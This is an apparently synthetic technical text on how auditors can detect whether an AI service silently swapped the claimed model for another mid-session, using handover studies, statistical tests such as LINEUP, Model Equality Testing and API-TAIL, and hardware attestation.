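Inconsistency isn't a sign of a cheaper model either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found low consistency in all of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

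### When another model answers the last turn

Khraishi and colleagues tested every ordered pair of nine models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The later model answered only the last turn. For each pair, they ran 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks:

- **CoQA** asks ten questions about a passage. The score is F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.
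- **Multi-IF** adds instructions over three turns, such as a required format, length or keyword. A conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all the accumulated instructions.

If s(A→B) is the score when model B answers after model A, the effect of the switch is

Δ(A→B) = s(A→B) − s(B→B).

The baseline is the later model continuing its own conversation. Switching models changed scores by −4.5 to +4.2 points of F1 on CoQA and by −7.6 to +13.1 percentage points on Multi-IF. At the 5% level, 16 of the 72 switches (22%) had a significant effect on CoQA and 18 (25%) on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce three or four on each. Nine of the 16 significant effects on CoQA were improvements, as were 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF.

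A switch can improve the later model's result because a good earlier model gives it a good example to follow. If the first two answers have the right format and stay within the length limit, the later model can do the same. Part of the gain on Multi-IF comes from the earlier model's own turns, since the score also reflects how well that model followed the instructions.

A user, by contrast, compares the answer after the switch with what the earlier model would have produced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46.5% of Multi-IF conversations on its own, and GPT-5-nano in 33.3%. When Sonnet wrote the first two answers and GPT-5-nano the last, the success rate was again 46.5%, so the downgrade did not show in the score. On CoQA, however, the same switch lowered F1 from Sonnet's 78.4 to 69.9, close to GPT-5-nano's own 68.9. Earlier answers can show a weak model what format to use, but they probably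 help less when the model must reread the passage for each question.

Khraishi and colleagues also separated the effect of the earlier model from that of the later one:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε.

Here μ is the average effect, α(A) is the earlier model's influence, β(B) is the later model's susceptibility to another model's history, and ε is any effect specific to the pair. When tested on pairs left out of the calculation, this sum explained 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano's susceptibility was 7.8 points above average and Sonnet 4.5's was 4.2 points below.

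An auditor shouldn't assume these values apply to other work. The correlation between the two benchmarks was about 0.6 for a model's influence, but only about 0.2 for its susceptibility.

Steady performance is weak evidence that the model stayed the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, replaced the model behind an agent between sessions and kept its instructions and stored memories. Some replacements significantly changed how often the agent followed rules under pressure, and others did not. Asking the agent beforehand how it would behave didn't help, because every model's answer was full compliance.

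### When coding agents change models mid-task

Ganz and colleagues studied longer handovers, in which the later model has to finish a programming task. They used the same 500 problems as Bjarnason and colleagues and switched in both directions between the weak and strong models of each pair (Haiku and Opus for Claude, Luna and Sol for GPT). They chose seven switch points based on how many steps the starting model usually needed for tasks of that difficulty. They did 58,000 runs in total, including those in which one model did everything.

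The later model always started with the files as the earlier one had left them. It also had either the full history, a summary by the earlier model, a summary it wrote itself from the full history, or no history. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points.

| What the later model received | Claude downshift | GPT downshift | Claude escalation | GPT escalation |
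|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, strong model throughout | 75.8 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Full history | 65.6 | 81.0 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Summary by the earlier model | 66.8 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Summary by the later model | 63.7 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| No history, only the edited files | 60.9 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| No switch, weak model throughout | 54.6 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 58.7 |

The scores without a switch differ between directions because each column includes only tasks that lasted long enough to reach the switch, and which tasks last that long depends on the starting model.

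When a silent swap to a weaker model passes on the full history, much of the drop in ability doesn't show. After such a switch, Haiku kept about half of Opus's advantage and Luna kept 79% of Sol's. The strong model may already have found the relevant code and chosen an approach, leaving the weak one to finish the job. The edited files explain only part of the retained advantage. When Ganz and colleagues kept the files but removed the history, the success rate fell by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT. The weak model also took more steps after the switch than it did when given the earlier model's summary, 1.6 times as many for Claude and twice as many for GPT, apparently because it had to work out again what the strong model had known.

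The full history has the opposite effect in an escalation. Opus recovered only 47% of the gap between Haiku and Opus, and Sol recovered 36% of the gap between Luna and Sol. Removing the history raised the success rate by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, so the weak model's record itself hurt performance. It can contain wrong guesses and dead ends, and the strong model may copy the weak one's habits. The files probably hurt too, since Opus still recovered only 64% of the gap without the history.

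Summaries made less difference, changing the success rate by at most 2.6 points compared with the full history. In a separate comparison, Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, and its success rate rose only slightly, from 69.3% to 70.5%.

A customer who pays for a stronger model halfway through a task and sees little improvement therefore can't conclude that the service failed to switch. The bill may be better evidence. Switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.40 for Haiku alone and $0.72 for Opus alone. Restarting the task with Opus would have cost $0.90, including Haiku's discarded steps, and solved more tasks.

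The timing of a switch to a weaker model also affects how easy it is to notice. Haiku kept 35% of Opus's advantage when it took over early and 61% when it took over late. With GPT, timing made little difference, with 81% kept after an early switch and 77% after a late one.

Ganz and colleagues found a different pattern in 535 conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. For Claude, switching from the strong model to the weaker one kept only 31% of the strong model's advantage, while switching the other way recovered 86% of the gap. Only the later model receives the complete request, so its ability matters more. On database queries, Opus alone succeeded in 72.0% of cases and Haiku alone in 51.4%. When Opus answered every message except the last and Haiku wrote the final query, the rate was 55.1%. A downgrade should therefore be easier to notice in a chat whose last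 message changes the task than in a long programming job whose requirements were clear from the start.

### How much one failure proves

The Claude downshift figures allow a rough calculation. Opus alone fails 24.2% of the programming tasks, and a session that switches from Opus to Haiku fails 34.4%. One failure therefore multiplies the odds of a downshift by

0.344 / 0.242 = 1.42.

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model was swapped, or odds of 1 to 9. For the Claude pair, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.42, which raises the chance of a swap to about 14%. A success multiplies them by 0.656 / 0.758 = 0.87, which lowers the chance slightly. For the GPT pair, a failure multiplies the odds by 1.34. With several tasks, the auditor multiplies the factors together.

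| Result | Odds of a downshift multiply by | Chance of a downshift, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 0.87 | 9% |
| One failure | 1.42 | 14% |
| Four failures in ten tasks | 1.7 | 16% |
| Five failures in a row | 5.8 | 39% |

The multiplication is valid only if the tasks are independent and any downshift affected all of them. Tasks within one session usually aren't independent. If the model misreads a file in turn 5, the mistake stays in the history and can spoil turns 6 and 7, so three bad answers may come from one failure.

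Users also tend to notice a bad streak and forget the uneventful sessions before it. If Opus fails 24.2% of tasks and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least three failures in a row is 18% over 20 tasks and 42% over 50. Many users of an unchanged model will therefore see what looks like a sudden decline.

### Comparing success rates over many tasks

An organization with many sessions can compare the success rate in suspect sessions with the rate in sessions it knows the claimed model handled. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of tasks it needs in each group is

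n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With success rates of 75.8% and 65.6%, n is about 300 tasks in each group. Detecting the GPT downshift, a difference of only 4.8 points, takes about 940. On hard programming tasks, the Claude success rates were about 59% and 36%, so about 70 in each group would be enough. That figure is very uncertain because Ganz and colleagues had only about 27 hard tasks at each switch point.

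The estimate of 300 holds only if the tasks are independent and equally difficult in both groups, and every suspect session contains a downshift at about the same stage as in the experiment. The rates must also hold for the organization's own models and work, although Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition. If only half the suspect sessions contain a downshift, the expected difference falls to 5.1 points and each group needs about 1,200 tasks.

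Running the same tasks on the reference model and the suspect service can reduce the number of tasks needed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two results differ. Let b be the number of tasks that only the reference model solves and c the number that only the suspect service solves. If the two are equally able, each of these tasks is equally likely to be solved by either one, so b should be close to half of b + c. An auditor can calculate the probability that a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur by chance.

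If the results differ on 20% of tasks and the success rates still differ by 10.2 points, about 150 tasks, each run in both conditions, would give the same 80% chance of detection. If the results differ on 30% of tasks, about 220 tasks are needed. Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out tasks whose results are unlikely to differ, since they add cost without helping the test.

Even a highly significant decline doesn't show what caused it. Kübler and colleagues designed their method to check whether a model had become worse after an operator made it cheaper to run, for example by reducing its numerical precision. So the claimed model, run at lower precision, could fail such a test just as a substitute could. A pass rate also doesn't show which model answered, so the auditor would still need a label, a signature or a fingerprint to identify a substitute.

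### Failing at something that worked before

A failure is stronger evidence of a swap when the assistant succeeded at the same task earlier in the session. Suppose the theatre manager's assistant left refunded tickets out of the totals in turns 2, 3 and 4, then counted them as sales in turn 7. It had already handled refunds correctly, and the method was still in the history, so an unusually hard problem is a less likely explanation.

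If the claimed model would make this mistake 2% of the time and the substitute 20%, the mistake multiplies the odds of a swap by 10, which raises a 10% probability to 53%. These rates are illustrative, because none of the studies above measured how often a model fails at something it did correctly earlier in the session. Both rates are also easy to misjudge.

A few successes don't establish that the claimed model rarely fails. After Devstral-2 had solved a task once, it had a 23% chance (1 − 49.1/63.5) of failing at least one of its next four attempts. At the 95% confidence level, five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, and twenty in a row with one as high as 14%.

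Repeated runs can show which tasks a model passes or fails consistently. In *AgentLens* (2026), the same GLM-5.1 model attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A failure on one of the 15 would be stronger evidence of a swap than a failure on one of the 16. Those attempts all started afresh, but within a session a model can look back at its earlier solution, which should make it more likely to pass the same task again.

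The substitute can also see that solution, so it may copy the claimed model's treatment of refunds and get turn 7 right, for the same reason that Haiku did better after Opus than on its own. If this lowers the substitute's failure rate from 20% to 5%, the mistake multiplies the odds of a swap by only 2.5, and the 10% suspicion rises to 22%.

The auditor should also check that the task was the same. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning can make some models fail. The ticket file may have changed between turns 4 and 7, or a summary may have removed the earlier method from the history. A lower effort setting or a very long session could also explain the mistake.

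Later answers can help distinguish a slip from a lasting downshift. If the manager asks for two more totals and the assistant handles the refunds correctly both times, turn 7 was probably a slip, unless the service chooses a model separately for each message. If the assistant keeps counting refunds as sales, a swap becomes somewhat more likely, but the claimed model could also be copying its own mistake from turn 7, which is now in the history. Asking for the totals again in a copy of the session that ends before turn 7 avoids this problem.

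## Ruling out false alarms and testing against the claimed model

An auditor who finds a sudden change in style, habits or ability should first check whether something in the model's input changed at that point, or whether the provider changed how it ran the model. If neither explains the change, the best test is to have the claimed model continue from the same history several times and see whether the suspect answer stands out from those continuations.

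### Changes that resemble a swap

| Change | How it can resemble a swap | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | Code or tables replace prose, and the classifier's score drops | Other sessions in which the claimed model handled that topic |
| Long history | The model's favourite words and choices drift | Honest sessions of the same length |
| Compaction | The assistant forgets details and repeats searches | The raw request, for a summary in place of old turns |
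| New system prompt | Answers become shorter or change tone | The system prompt before and after the break |
| Lower reasoning effort | Answers come faster, with fewer checks | The effort setting, the number of reasoning tokens and the client's release notes |
| Sampling settings | The wording becomes odder or more repetitive | The temperature and related settings in the request |
| Reduced precision | Errors become slightly more common | The operator's description of how it runs the model |
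| Server fault | Stray characters appear, or some users get bad answers and others don't | Incident reports, and the same request sent through another official host |

Someone who has only a copied chat can check the topic and the length, but not much else.

Claude Code users encountered three such changes in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because long thinking sometimes made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had stayed the same. A message in the program had explained the new default, so the effort setting would have been the first thing to check.

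On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. The deletions also stopped the server from reusing its cache, which is another possible sign of a swap. But this bug caused cache misses turn after turn, while a lasting swap should cause one miss before the cache builds up again for the new model.

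The last change, on 16 April, was a new system prompt instruction that limited notes between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. An auditor who saw the notes shrink that day might have suspected a switch to a model that writes fewer of them. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

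None of this affected developers who called the models directly. A developer who sent the same task straight to the API and got a better answer could easily have mistaken a fault in Claude Code for a model swap. A fair comparison has to copy everything the model received in the suspect session, including the system prompt, the effort setting and any gaps in the history.

Server faults are harder to check from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year. One initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, rising to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a session could get worse at one turn and stay worse, as it would after a downshift.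 Anthropic doesn't say whether those servers ran exactly the same weights.

Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A user could easily have taken these as evidence that a Chinese company's model was answering. This bug didn't affect Anthropic's models on other companies' platforms, so sending the same request through one of those would have been a useful check. The remaining bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

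An incident page is less useful when it lists no incident. The routing bug began on 5 August, but according to Anthropic's log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported finding the causes only on 12 September. There may also be no single fault to find. When users of OpenAI's programming agent Codex complained of a decline, Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found no single large cause and attributed the decline to several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour, some of which features such as compaction had encouraged. These are all the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

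Reduced precision is unlikely to explain a strong signal from a style classifier. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell four open models from copies with 8-bit weights. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models' test scores also barely changed, although the small Llama 3 model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

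### Random digits and the wrong reference sample

Fingerprint contagion makes ordinary answers hard to attribute, so an auditor may prefer to use an active probe, a question whose answer has little to do with style, such as "Pick a random digit". Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different choices, so a few answers can reveal a lot about which model is responding.

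Tian copied sessions up to turn 5 and then asked for coin flips, digits, whole numbers and strings of ten digits, three times each. He set the threshold using the claimed model's answers in fresh conversations. The probes detected every substitute, including those continuing from another model's history.

In long sessions, the test also flagged models that hadn't been swapped, with false alarm rates of 28% for Claude Sonnet, 34% for Haiku, 53% for MiniMax and 100% for Gemma. In fresh conversations, Gemma chose the digit 3 in 94% of cases, but after a long conversation it chose 7 in 77% of cases because the history had changed its answer.

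False alarms make a positive result much less informative. If one long Sonnet session in ten contains a swap, only 28% of flags are correct. With Gemma, the test flags every session, so a flag gives the auditor no information.

The questions used by LLMmap, the program from the reseller study, had the same problem. They caused false flags in 35% to 100% of long honest sessions, depending on the model, partly because the answers began to refer to the conversation.

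An auditor with access to the official model can fix this by collecting reference answers after similar histories. With that change, the random-number probes still detected 89% to 100% of substitutes. Factual questions were also more reliable. Tian rebuilt a simplified version of KBF, which uses questions about numerical facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, such as boiling points and summit heights. With KBF's own calibration rule, this version flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of sessions with a substitute. But the method works only if the claimed model gives stable answers to enough questions. Gemma and Qwen each had 118 usable facts, while OLMo had six, too few for a test.

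### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a more general way to compare a service with a reference model, by testing whether their answers could have come from the same source. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts to both and collects about ten answers per prompt from each.

The test then measures how similar the answers are. Its similarity score k is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the reference and y and y′ are answers from the service, the distance is

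MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of answers. If both sets come from the same source, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within each one, so the distance should be near zero. AgentProv, the tool-choice test by Wang and colleagues, also uses MMD but counts matching tool choices instead of matching tokens. AgentProv and the token-based test use the same random shuffling to check whether chance could explain the distance.

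In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models, including ones with reduced precision or a hidden watermark. It detected every switch between models from different families, but only about 75% of some switches within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per service, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

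That doesn't mean 11 services were using another model. Some differed from Meta's version by more than a completely different model would, so even a large distance isn't proof of a swap. A formatting error can be enough to cause a difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran the same kind of test on a Mistral model from one provider and detected a difference every time. The provider had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When the researchers restored the space, they detected a difference 21% of the time.

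Long conversations create a different problem, because the conversation history changes an honest model's answers. Tian compared nine honest models' answers in long sessions with their own answers in fresh conversations. The test rejected all nine, in 55% to 100% of repetitions depending on the model. When both sets of answers came from fresh conversations, it rejected honest models only 1% to 11% of the time. The test correctly detected a difference between the two sets of answers, but the difference came from the history rather than a change of model.

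### Ranking one answer among many

The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. Zhu and colleagues compare that answer with 100 answers from a copy of the claimed model that they run themselves. They score each answer by how high its words rank in the claimed model's list of likely next words, then calculate the share of reference answers that score lower than the suspect one.

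If 30 of the 100 references score lower, the share r is about 0.3. One value of r tells the auditor little, but over many prompts the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service is honest. Too many values near either end suggest a different model. RUT measures the unevenness with

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where n is the number of prompts and r₁ to rₙ are the values in ascending order. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th value would fall if the spread were perfectly even.

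RUT detected most replacements by another model, and did so better than Model Equality Testing. It had more trouble detecting copies run at reduced precision. Its detection rate, averaged over every proportion of altered answers from none to all, was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies.

RUT has two limitations for someone investigating a session. Its scores require the claimed model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't release for Claude and OpenAI doesn't release for the GPT models its customers pay for. RUT also uses separate prompts, so it doesn't account for how a long conversation affects a model's responses.

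### LINEUP, step by step

LINEUP, which Tian proposes, uses a similar ranking but gives the reference model the same history as the suspect answer. The name comes from a police lineup. The test works as follows:

1. Copy the session's history up to the turn being audited, including any suspect answers already in it, and add the user's next message.
2. Send this to the official claimed model m times, with the same settings and reasoning effort as in the suspect session.
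3. Score the suspect answer and the m reference answers for their resemblance to the claimed model, for example with a style classifier.
4. Convert the suspect answer's rank into a number, u.
5. Repeat this for several turns and combine the results.

The formula for u is

u = (L + V × (E + 1)) / (m + 1).

L is the number of reference answers that score lower than the suspect answer, and E is the number that have the same score. V is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small u means the suspect answer looks less like the claimed model than that model's own answers do.

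To see why this controls false alarms, suppose the service is honest and m is 4. The suspect answer and the four references come from the same model, with the same history and settings, so the suspect answer has a 20% chance of landing in each of the five places in the ranking. The random number V spreads each place evenly over a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. An honest service is therefore equally likely to produce any value of u in that range, and u falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time.

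The test flags only 5% of honest sessions even if the scoring method is poor. An auditor could rank the answers by how often they contain the letter "e" and get the same false alarm rate, though the test would then miss most substitutes. The rate also stays the same if the history has changed the claimed model's style, because the history has changed the reference answers in the same way.

To combine k turns, LINEUP uses Fisher's method:

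F = −2 × (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ).

If the service is honest, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The auditor flags the session if F is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

### A worked example

Leaving its tool calls aside for now, take the theatre session. Its substitute's first answer, in turn 5, scored 4 logits. Suppose the auditor sends the same history and question to the claimed model four times and gets answers that score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The suspect answer is the lowest of the five, so L and E are both 0. If the tie-breaker V is 0.5,

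u = (0 + 0.5 × 1) / 5 = 0.1.

Then F is −2 × ln 0.1, or 4.6. The limit for one turn is 5.99, so this answer isn't enough to flag the session. Suppose the suspect answers in turns 6, 7 and 8 also rank lowest, with the same tie-breaker each time.

| Turns combined | F | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.49 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 15.5 |

For all four turns together, F is 18.4, which is above the limit of 15.5, so the test rejects the claim that the official model wrote them. Three turns would also have been enough here, but the auditor has to choose the number of turns beforehand. Stopping as soon as F passes a limit gives an honest service several chances to fail and raises the false-positive rate above 5%.

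One ordinary-looking answer can change the result. If the suspect answer in turn 7 had ranked in the middle, with u = 0.5, the four turns would have given 15.2, just under the limit.

The example also shows why one turn isn't enough when there are only four references. Even an answer that looks nothing like the claimed model can rank no lower than last, where u is V / 5. That is below 0.05 only when V is below 0.25, so the test can catch at most a quarter of such answers from a single turn. If the suspect answer ranks last in all four turns, the test flags the session about 96% of the time, and the tie-breakers cause the remaining misses.

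### Results and cost

Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 160 sessions with no substitution and 240 in which a substitute model took over after turn 4. With four references for each of four turns, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of the sessions with no substitution (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.4%) and detected 81% of the substitutions.

Detection varied a good deal between pairs.

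| Claimed model | Substitute | Sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | 78% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 57% |

If one session in ten contains a swap, then at these overall rates a flag is correct 62% of the time. A session that passes still has about a 2% chance of containing a swap. So a single flag is a good reason to ask the provider for its logs, but it isn't enough to accuse the provider of swapping models.

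LINEUP doesn't remove contagion. With a strong classifier, it did only slightly better than an ordinary threshold based on honest sessions from the same time, and its advantage in detecting Haiku could have been due to chance. But LINEUP works without those honest sessions, and its advantage was larger with a weaker classifier, where it detected 75% of substitutions compared with 55% for the threshold.

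Using two references per turn instead of one also raised the share of substitutions LINEUP detected after four turns from 29% to 51%. A version that compared answers using the neural classifier's internal numbers and the distance formula from Model Equality Testing caught every substitution after four turns and wrongly flagged 5% of sessions with no substitution. Tian added that analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

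An audit of four turns takes 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. That is cheap for one disputed session, but checking 1,000 Sonnet sessions would cost about $450, so a company with heavy traffic would probably check a sample.

### Timing, settings and random mixing

The reference answers should come from the same time as the suspect answer, within the same minute if possible. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and LINEUP wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. That run also used a different reasoning effort from the main test, so the delay may not be the only cause. Nobody has measured how long a delay is safe. The timing requirement is a serious limitation for someone who opens a record a month later, because the provider may have updated or withdrawn the claimed model by then, and a low rank could reflect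 the update.

Small differences in settings cause fewer false alarms if the scores come from a style classifier. On open models, Tian changed the temperature, restricted the choice of words, added a system prompt or reduced the precision to 8 bits. The test flagged 0% to 14% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% when nothing had changed. When Tian scored each answer by its probability under the claimed model instead, the test flagged every session with a changed temperature. An auditor who wants to know which model answered should therefore use a classifier, and keep probability scores for contracts that specify the exact settings.

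The test is weaker when a service mixes models at random. If each answer has a 50% chance of coming from another model, LINEUP detects 78% to 79% of sessions after eight turns. With a 25% chance, it detects only 35% to 36%, even with eight references per turn, because most answers still come from the claimed model and their ordinary ranks dilute the evidence from the others.

LINEUP also gives one result for all the audited turns, so it doesn't show where a switch happened. An auditor could test turns 1 to 4 and turns 5 to 8 separately. But if each test has a 5% false-positive rate, an honest session has almost a 10% chance of failing at least one. Using stricter limits for each test would lower that chance.

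### Agents that run tools

Nobody has yet tested LINEUP on agents that run tools, although Tian describes coding agents as the most common use of relays. In a small trial on open models, he added a long system prompt and definitions of five tools. The test flagged 3% to 6% of sessions with no substitution and detected 81% to 93% of substitutions. But no tools ran, and only 1% of answers contained a tool call, so these were still mostly chat sessions.

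The theatre session shows why real agents are harder to test. To answer the question about weekday sales, the claimed model might first call a tool to open the ticket file, and the auditor would have to run that call before getting a comparable answer. The file may have changed since the session, and another reference run might choose a different tool. The auditor could instead compare only the next tool call at each step, but would then need a score for tool calls instead of a style classifier.

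### Alternatives that need weights or special hardware

If the claimed model's weights are public, an auditor can use API-TAIL, which is designed to tolerate differences between honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising its words are to the claimed model. For each word, it compares the actual surprise s with the expected surprise H, and then calculates

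z = the sum of (s − H) / the square root of the sum of σ²,

where σ² is how much the surprise normally varies at that word. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so API-TAIL chooses the temperature that brings them closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if that count is higher than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

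API-TAIL flagged at most 6.9% of audits for any of 26 honest services. When a service replaced one answer in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16 in total. Model Equality Testing and RUT detected none of these substitutions in the settings where API-TAIL's developers compared them, but the developers had adapted both of those tests themselves. API-TAIL never detected one older Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, when that model supplied a tenth of the longer answers. Like RUT, API-TAIL tests a service through separate requests, so it can't show that the model was swapped during a particular session.

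Hardware attestation checks the software that is running rather than the text of the answers. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce signed evidence of the program and weights loaded into it. The customer checks this evidence against published values for the claimed model. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on one Nvidia chip. The protection reduced tokens per second by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works.

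Attestation would provide stronger evidence than the other methods here, but the provider has to offer it. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to publish values that customers can use to check the software and weights. Ruling out a mid-session swap would require evidence for every answer, because a check at turn 1 doesn't show which model answered at turn 5.

A provider trying to hide a substitution can weaken any of the text-based tests, so a pass is less reassuring when there is reason to suspect fraud.

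| What the auditor has | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a copied chat | Style comparison with honest sessions | Gives a lead, rarely a verdict |
| A current chat and access to the official model | LINEUP | Needs several turns and references from the same time |
| Access to both the service and the official model | Model Equality Testing, with fresh conversations on both sides | Also reacts to changes in settings or formatting |
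| The claimed model's weights | RUT or API-TAIL | Tests the service, not a particular session |
| An agent service that accepts test tasks | AgentProv | Needs hundreds of tool choices |
| Signed evidence from the provider's hardware | Attestation | The provider has to offer it |

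## What a later model can recognise in the session it inherits

An auditor could also simply ask the model that is answering now whether it wrote the earlier answers. Its reply is hard to interpret, partly because people run together four things that a model might do:

1. process another model's text differently from its own
2. say, when someone asks, that the text is not its own
3. say so without being asked
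4. work out why another author was there

A model that can do one of these may still fail at the next. Larger chat models do the first quite consistently, the second unevenly, and the third almost never. Nobody has measured the fourth.

### Lower entropy on its own text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ,

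where pᵥ is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If two words are equally likely and nothing else is possible, H is 0.69 nats. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, H is 0.33, and if one word is certain, H is 0.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models from different companies answer the same 20 prompts. They gave every answer to every model and measured the entropy of each model's predictions as it read. Each model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The gap grew with model size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

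The effect comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage, the text predictor showed no gap before this training. Training on example answers produced a gap, but only for text in the assistant's turns. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text in the user's turns and to text outside any chat. A swap leaves the earlier model's answers in the assistant's turns, where the effect first appears during training.

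One control experiment resembles a model swap. A chat model read identically formatted conversations in which the assistant's turns contained either its own answers or those of a small Qwen model. The internal patterns it used to track entropy and surprise were almost unrelated in the two cases. But a Qwen model with 3 billion weights is easy to tell apart from the chat model, and two models from the same family might differ much less.

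Part of the mechanism seems to be surprise. If S is how unexpected the latest token was (−ln p), the change in entropy from one token to the next roughly follows

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

When a model reads text sampled from its own predictions, the surprisal S equals the entropy H on average, so the first term averages to zero. Text that is more surprising than the model's predictions imply raises entropy. The constant β is strongly negative in chat format, so entropy falls there even when the tokens are about as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey also directly changed the model's internal representation of surprise, and entropy changed with it.

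The model may still be unable to report what it has read. One experiment tested such reports with a prefill, which is text placed in a model's turn that the model did not write. Llama 3.1 70B was asked to think of a food, given "Haggis is" as the start of its answer, and then asked whether someone had supplied that beginning. In the five subject areas where short prefills worked reliably, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

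The researchers then overwrote what the model had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored for a request about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. This worked even when they made the change after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. Changing only the part connected with entropy and surprise had no effect, while changing everything else reproduced the full effect. The report therefore uses a different mechanism from the entropy effect, one that compares the answer with what the model was set to say. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models checking text against their earlier intentions.

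A model's answer about whether it wrote a text can be unreliable. In a related experiment, G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked the same Llama model whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It claimed its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and those by its base version with about the same probability. It almost never claimed famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although its entropy on them was very low. It claimed summaries it had written in the role of a librarian with a probability of 0.89, but those it had written as a pirate with a probability of only 0.05. A new system prompt that changes the assistant's tone could therefore lead a model to deny having written its own earlier text.

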